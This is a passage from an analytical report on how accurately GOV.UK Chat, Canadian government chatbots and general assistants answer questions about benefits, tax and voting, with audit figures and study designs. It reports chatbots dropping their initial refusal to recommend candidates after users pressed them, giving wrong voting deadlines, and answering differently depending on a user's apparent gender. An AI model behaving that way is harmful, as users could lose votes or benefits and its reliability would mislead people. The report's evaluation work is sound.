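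Everything so far concerns only in-scope questions, and the Service decides which questions are in scope. It reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, half of the 2,670 asked. It doesn't say whether the other half were out of scope or whether it reviewed only a sample. If they were all out of scope, only about 40% of all questions got an accurate answer. Some of the out-of-scope questions would have been greetings or requests that no chatbot should grant, but others may have been reasonable questions that GOV.UK doesn't cover. For example, some users wanted an adviser who could see their records.

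### Partial answers and clarifying questions

When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot can give a partial one and point to the closest guidance. The Service considers this, or no answer, better than a misleading reply. A partial answer is often the most helpful response, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If 50 of the 120 unanswered questions got partial answers instead, the answer rate would rise from 88% to 93%. Accuracy would fall to 85% if assessors marked all 50 as inaccurate, and rise to almost 91% if they marked them all as accurate. Reporting partial answers separately would avoid this problem.

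The Service introduced clarifying questions after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of the way they had phrased their question. Asking whether the person had any income besides the pension would have helped with LITRG's question about the winter fuel payment. But LITRG's wording was clear, and a system that looks only for ambiguous phrasing may not detect that a condition is missing.

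Clarifying questions also help only if people answer them. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports that in trials of AI Answers, Canada's federal chatbot, some users didn't answer its clarifying questions, apparently because they hadn't scrolled down far enough to see them. The team added a scroll indicator. Tests that simulate a user who always replies, such as Public Benefits Bench, would miss this problem. If testers count a clarifying question as an answer, they also count conversations in which the person gave up before getting the information. They could avoid this by counting only conversations that end with a usable answer.

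Canada's chatbot is also an example of how a design change can remove difficult questions from a test. In June 2025, 12% of the questions to AI Answers were one or two words long, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). In July the team blocked very short questions, gave people instructions on how to ask and offered them a search instead. It also cut the maximum question length from 400 characters to 260, because long questions were often confusing or included attempts at manipulation.

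These changes are sensible, but a blocked question produces no answer to mark, so accuracy can rise without any answer getting better. The length limit may also exclude details that matter. One of the team's examples, a four-sentence question about pension cheques, is about 225 characters long. Someone who needs to explain their income, household and immigration status could easily exceed the limit.

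### Is it better than ChatGPT?

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than "widely-used consumer AI assistants" on government questions. This is plausible because the chatbot searches only official British guidance, while a general assistant may find a commercial site or a rule from another country. But the Service hasn't named the assistants or said whether they could search the web. It also hasn't published their scores, the number of questions or the date of the test. DSIT's record from October 2025 describes the chatbot as "beating industry standards", again without figures.

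The scoring could favour GOV.UK Chat even if everyone marked fairly. The UK test by Majithia and colleagues found that general assistants rarely decline to answer. Suppose one answered all 1,000 questions in the earlier example and got 852 right. It would score 85% against GOV.UK Chat's 90%, while giving 60 more people an accurate answer and 60 more a wrong one. A fair comparison would report how many accurate and how many wrong answers each system gave.

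Assessors judge answers by the standards of GOV.UK content. A general assistant marked the same way could lose marks for including a correct detail from an HMRC manual or for writing in an unfamiliar style.

An outside body that wanted to repeat the test would have some of what it needs:

| Material | What the Service has released |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's code | Public, but some configuration files are in a private repository |
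| The testing software | Public, but most tests need the chatbot running on the tester's computer |
| Test questions and ideal answers | Not public, according to DSIT's record |
| Marking standard | The six criteria, without detailed instructions |
| Live monitoring software | Private |
| Results for consumer assistants | Only the claim that they scored lower |

Keeping some of this private is reasonable, because people could use details of the safety checks to get around them, and real questions may contain personal information. Developers could also tune a chatbot to questions they have seen, so an outside tester would do better to write new ones than to use the Service's set.

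A tester would need access to a fixed version of the chatbot, the pages it retrieves for each question, and a copy of GOV.UK from the same date. The documentation for *govuk-chat* refers to a frozen copy of the search index for testing, so developers already have something similar. A national auditor or university could use that copy to run thousands of questions, then put the same questions to named versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with search turned on. Anyone with the app can ask a few questions by hand, as LITRG did, but they can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from Claude.

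In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government assesses the chatbot through "structured user testing and independent evaluation". The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't name the evaluator or give any results. The AI Security Institute has tested the chatbot's resistance to manipulation, but those tests don't show whether its answers about tax are right.

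### Since the launch

GOV.UK Chat became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall puts the app's registered users at 563,000, so about 1.4% of them had used the chatbot. The Service reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but published no new accuracy figure or answer rate.

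LITRG's test that month is the main outside evidence. The chatbot answered some questions well. When asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest has to file a tax return, it correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still require a return. Overall, though, LITRG found the chatbot's accuracy on tax questions lower than the official 90%. LITRG's sample was small, and it didn't publish an accuracy rate.

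Both findings could be right, because 90% is an average across all topics. If tax questions are harder than, say, passport questions, accuracy on tax could be well below 90%. People ask most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, so separate scores for those three would be more useful than another overall figure.

In August the Service still described the chatbot as experimental. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) covers changes to the chatbot's appearance and warnings, but not its accuracy. New users now see three short screens, one with a warning that AI can make mistakes and advice to check the sources. The chatbot was still available only in the app, though the Service had planned to start testing ways to add it to the website later in 2026.

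The government hopes the chatbot will reduce calls to its helplines. Trendall reports that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could handle up to half of the queries. If 50,000 people a day asked it in-scope questions instead of phoning, and the pilot rates held, about 4,400 would get an inaccurate or incomplete answer and 6,000 would get no answer.

### Two Canadian chatbots

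AI Answers, which Canada.ca expects to launch in the 2026–27 financial year, has higher published scores than GOV.UK Chat. When someone asks a question, AI Answers searches federal websites and downloads pages instead of using a prepared index. In its trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the answers.

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% |
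| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% |

The two governments count accuracy differently, so these scores don't show that AI Answers is better. Canada's figure appears to be the share of answers without errors. The Canada.ca Experience Office separately reports "golden" answers, which are fully correct and useful. In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate but only 80.5% were golden. GOV.UK requires an answer to meet every publishing standard, which is closer to the golden category. Canada's reports also give no answer rate.

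The number of answers that experts checked in Canada's first trial is uncertain. The report says they evaluated 800, but later puts the share checked at 13%, which would be about 230. In the third trial, an automated system did 174 of the 1,155 evaluations. The checks also helped departments find outdated or missing information on their own pages.

Canada's tax agency has a much weaker record with its chatbot, Charlie, which it introduced in 2020. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that auditors asked Charlie six questions and it got two right, while other public AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few for a reliable error rate or ranking, but the result is a reason not to assume that an official chatbot is more accurate than a general one. The agency's internal testing had at one point found that Charlie met a 70% accuracy threshold.

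In November 2025 the agency replaced that version with one based on generative AI. The new version scored about 90% before release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025), but the agency said it couldn't confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. It could estimate accuracy from a random sample. If experts marked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

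The auditors also tested the agency's phone lines, so the chatbot scores can be compared with human ones. Agents answered general questions about individual tax accurately 17% of the time, and general questions about business tax or benefits just over 54% of the time, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (2025). Agents did much better on questions about a caller's own account, which GOV.UK Chat can't answer. The Service's reports on GOV.UK Chat give no accuracy figure for British helplines, so it isn't clear whether people who use the chatbot instead of phoning will get more correct answers.

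## What a wrong answer does to the person who asked

If GOV.UK Chat's pilot rates hold, about 88 of every 1,000 in-scope questions get an inaccurate or incomplete answer. Some people who receive those answers lose nothing, because the mistake concerns a detail they don't need or they check the linked page. Others may miss a deadline or never claim money they are entitled to. An error rate counts all of these answers equally, while a harm rate would count only those that leave someone worse off.

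To measure directly how often wrong answers harm people, researchers would have to follow people for weeks after they got their answers. The closest substitute is in tests of election information, where researchers have judged what could happen to a voter who believed each answer.

### Grading errors by consequence

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned the largest of these tests, which covered 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers copied most of their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what people type. In an October sample, Gardner reports, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Fewer than half of those, or 5.9% of all answers about how to vote, had mistakes judged serious enough that someone who relied on them might vote too late or leave out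 a necessary step.

Error rates also varied widely between products. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Gardner doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the margin of error is unknown.

De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, wrote ordinary voter questions as well as five questions per state that contained false or disputed claims. They asked every question in both English and Spanish and collected 2,400 responses. For each ordinary question, the researchers first wrote out everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions. Analysts then labelled the answers complete, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate.

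Two answers with the same label can have very different effects. The last column of this table is an inference, because the researchers did not follow any voters.

| State | What models told voters | The rule in June 2026 | Likely effect on someone who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | You have five business days after the election to fix a signature problem on your ballot | Five calendar days | Arrives too late, and the ballot doesn't count |
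| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can void a mail ballot | A date error alone can't void it | Usually just takes more care over the date |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness | Looks for another witness, and may not find one in time |
| Several states | Anyone can return another voter's ballot | Some states restrict this, sometimes with criminal penalties | May break the law while helping a relative |

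A wrong deadline does more harm when it is too late than when it is too early. In November 2026, Arizona's five calendar days ended on Sunday the 8th, while five business days would have ended on Tuesday the 10th. A voter who trusted the models' count of business days and went in on Monday would have missed the deadline. If the models had made the opposite mistake, the voter would have gone in early and lost nothing.

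The label "incomplete" is just as hard to interpret. De la Fuente and colleagues define an incomplete answer as one that omits a necessary step and so could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But when they estimate how many English answers could seriously mislead a voter, they count only the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate, and describe the 16% that were incomplete as lacking useful information. By their own definition, some of that 16% could also cause someone to lose their vote. On the other hand, some of the inaccurate answers contained a false statement that was irrelevant to the question.

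Other audits in 2026 reported much higher failure rates, partly because they counted different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI that also assessed answers for bias and choice of sources. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that, in a test by the think tank Demos on the Scottish election, AI services gave wrong election dates and said voters needed ID when they didn't.

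| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Demos, Scotland | Misinformation | 34% |
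| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Any fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The questions and models also differ, so the table doesn't show which tests are stricter. But much the same answers could lead to a headline that chatbots fail 90% of the time or one that they mislead people 6% of the time.

To grade an answer by its consequences, a marker has to work out what the person would do next and whether they could undo the damage. For example, someone wrongly told that they qualify for SNAP may waste an afternoon on an application that the agency rejects, while someone wrongly told that they don't may go without help for months.

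Suppose one chatbot gives 14 wrong answers per 100, two of which would make someone lose a benefit or a vote. Another gives eight wrong answers per 100, but six would have consequences that serious. The second has a lower error rate but makes three times as many serious errors. Combining minor and serious errors into a single score would mean deciding how many wasted afternoons equal a lost vote. Researchers can avoid that by reporting the number of errors at each level of seriousness.

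In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had experts rate AI models' answers for harm separately from accuracy. VOA reported that the experts rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Those models are obsolete, but separate ratings would work just as well for questions about benefits or visas, with a benefits adviser or immigration lawyer in place of the election experts.

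### The companies' replies

NPR reported the October results and those of its own test on 2 November, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises both. NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations on behalf of three invented New York voters. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for at least some of the voters.

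OpenAI replied that an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a fair criticism of NPR's own test, which OpenAI seems to have been addressing, but a weak reply to the 13.9% figure, since questions about how to vote don't push a chatbot towards a wrong answer.

In response to the larger study, an Anthropic spokesperson said the researchers had collected some answers through an API, which lets software query a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good said its internal comparison found Claude's API and web answers similar. Meta raised the same objection to the 2024 test, according to VOA.

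Claude did poorly in the other audit too, but that result can't settle the dispute because de la Fuente and colleagues also used an API. They acknowledge that consumer apps may have election safeguards that an API lacks. Researchers could settle it by putting the same questions to the app and the API on the same day, having markers grade the answers without knowing which came from the app and which from the API, and publishing the results.

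### Worse answers in Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers to the ordinary questions accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Outdated or inaccurate answers were more common in Spanish (18%, against 12% in English), but omissions caused most of the gap. Spanish speakers more often got the right basic answer without the deadline, exception or list of documents they would need to act on it. For questions about whether someone could vote by mail in a particular state, 77% of the English answers were complete, but only 42% of the Spanish ones were.

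Models that did well in English did not always do well in Spanish. GPT-5.5, the best model in English, scored only seven percentage points lower in Spanish, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second best, scored more than 20 points lower. Part of the problem may be that models did not always search. Answers without links, which probably came from models that had not searched, were complete only about a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

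The models scored 91% in English and 89% in Spanish at rejecting false claims. This suggests that they handle Spanish well enough and that the gap between the languages is mainly in practical detail. The five questions per state about false claims were easier, though, because they concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already fact-checked.

Innovating for the Public Good's study also found that 32% of voting answers in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The Spanish part covered only four questions in three states, so the exact gap may not apply elsewhere. A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong deadline, but it still leaves the person without an answer. Government websites may be no better, since Rutgers reports that SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish.

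In 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* had already reported that most of the models in a similar test did worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that general improvements in AI will close the gap and want developers to test completeness in each language separately. An agency that tests its chatbot only in English can't know whether the chatbot has the same problem.

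### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Even in one language, people write differently, and a model may pick up clues about their gender, age or ethnicity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tests whether these clues change the answers to factual questions, including questions about 50 US government benefits.

The researchers started with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before each test question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. Each benefit had two questions, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no". Each question contained all the facts needed to answer it, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. They then measured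 how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no".

Both models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. The differences appear to be very small. On the published chart, the effects for gender and ethnicity are no larger than about 0.05 in log-odds. If a model told 50% of men they were eligible, a difference of 0.05 would mean it told about 48.8% of women the same, or roughly 12 fewer per 1,000. If the figure for men were 90%, the figure for women would be about 89.5%.

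Kearney and colleagues also report that, in some of the subjects they tested, a model's answers differed significantly between groups on more than half of the questions. This sounds more alarming than the sizes above because, with thousands of conversations behind each question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. A significant difference in probability also may not change the answer the person sees.

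The researchers measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. If a model is slightly more likely to answer "no" for women, it will wrongly discourage more eligible women but wrongly encourage fewer ineligible ones. Its overall accuracy could stay the same while the harm increased, because missing out on a benefit usually does more harm than making a failed application.

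The cause is uncertain too. Some people may have stated their gender or ethnicity, and groups may have talked about different subjects, although the researchers controlled for the type of conversation. Both models are also much weaker than today's leading assistants. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying whether AI answers about elections vary by user, but they told the New York Times it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

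Researchers can't easily detect this problem with CitizenQuery-UK, even though its questions come with personas. Each question has its own persona, so a difference between two groups' scores might only mean that one group had harder questions. Researchers would need to ask the same question several times and change only the persona.

### Do people catch the errors?

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices it. Trained advisers should be the most likely to notice, so in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in the Los Angeles area. The caseworkers help people apply for public benefits, including SNAP, and had four years of experience on average.

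The researchers first created 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. They based the topics on federal records of mistakes in SNAP cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. GPT-4 drafted the questions. Quality-control auditors, who check SNAP cases for errors, then revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The suggestions were real model output, but the researchers controlled how many were wrong, setting the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

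| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the weakest chatbots helped on average, because they were right more often than the caseworkers were on their own. But the gains nearly stopped once the chatbot was about 80% accurate. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot could have scored close to 100% by copying it, yet they averaged 76%.

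Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they followed them didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both right and wrong suggestions, so they could measure the effect of each. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need before its right suggestions outweighed its wrong ones.

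| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time on such questions would make caseworkers less accurate, although the same chatbot accuracy would be very helpful on hard questions. An agency that knows only its chatbot's average accuracy can't tell whether the harm on easy questions is larger than the help on hard ones.

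The break-even figures are rough. Only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted most questions by difficulty according to how well the control group had done, which probably overstates unaided caseworkers' accuracy on the easy questions and understates it on the hard ones. The wrong suggestions were the most plausible ones available, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. Real caseworkers can also check a policy manual if they have time.

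People without that training seem to have the same difficulty. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer without an explanation or sources were right 67.2% of the time when the model was right and 21.8% when it was wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made errors harder to catch. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right one, and people with higher digital literacy were more likely to find it.

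Caseworkers may also stop using a tool that helps them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, close to the relative gain Gosciak and colleagues found, but use tended to decline during the pilot.

### How accurate are human advisers?

Whether a chatbot's errors are acceptable depends partly on where people would otherwise get their answers. The available figures for human accuracy range from 17%, which auditors found for Canadian phone agents answering individual tax questions, to 92.7% for CIVI's volunteers with a search engine. Much of this range must come from differences in the questions and working conditions. GOV.UK Chat's 90% can't be compared directly with the Canadian agents' 17%, because the auditors used their own questions and marking standard,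 and tax rules differ between the two countries.

Gosciak and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they also tested a real caseworker chatbot, built by the company Nava, on the questions from their experiment. It got 85% right, while the unaided caseworkers got 49%. The chatbot's score dropped to 76% when it had to write its own answers to 89 of the questions instead of choosing from a list. The caseworkers had no manual and no colleague to ask, and they said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. A chatbot can therefore beat experienced advisers working from memory, but the advisers might do much better with their usual resources.

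For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, compared the two on false stories spread by foreign governments. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results exposed them to more. The ranking may not hold for questions about housing benefit, which are very different from propaganda. But a test of public-service questions could use the same design to show whether people are better off with a chatbot than with the search results they used before.

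### An imperfect chatbot or an unanswered phone

Accuracy figures for phone lines leave out the people who never get through. Vals AI reports that callers to state SNAP offices routinely wait more than an hour, and expects people who can't reach a better source to ask general chatbots. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong could do more good than an accurate adviser few people can reach.

Whether it does depends on how many callers get an answer and how often that answer is right. In this table, the chatbot has GOV.UK Chat's pilot rates and the phone lines are invented:

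| Service | Right answers per 1,000 people | Wrong or incomplete | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 792 | 88 | 120 |
| Phone: 60% get through, 80% of answers right | 480 | 120 | 400 |
| Phone: 60% get through, 95% of answers right | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| Phone: 90% get through, 95% of answers right | 855 | 45 | 100 |

The chatbot is clearly better than the first phone line and clearly worse than the last. Compared with the middle one, it gives 222 more people a right answer and 58 more people a wrong one. That makes it the better choice unless a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good, with both measured against getting no answer.

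The table treats an unanswered call as the end of the matter, which favours the chatbot. Someone who can't get through knows they still need an answer, so they may call again or visit an advice charity. Someone with a confident wrong answer has no reason to keep looking. But people who wait an hour on hold may give up on a benefit, and a chatbot is available at night and at weekends.

The comparison also changes if an agency cuts phone staff because it has a chatbot. People who need someone to look at their records would then wait longer, and so would people who don't use the internet. A chatbot could be worth having alongside a phone line even if it would be a poor replacement for one.

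Researchers could settle part of the argument by asking the phone line, the chatbot and an ordinary search engine the same few hundred questions in the same week. Experts would grade every answer by its consequences, and the researchers would record each failed call as no answer. The Canadian auditors tested both phone agents and a chatbot, but they asked the chatbot only six questions.

Researchers would need a trial to find out what people do with the answers. They could recruit people with real questions, assign them at random to the chatbot or the phone line, and contact them a few weeks later. Gosciak and colleagues caution that outcomes such as whether someone receives SNAP depend on much besides the advice. It would be more practical to measure whether each person took the right next step, such as applying for the correct benefit or sending a form before the deadline. If 10% of callers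 and 7% of chatbot users took a wrong step, the trial would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need roughly another 1,350 Spanish speakers in each group to detect the same difference among them.
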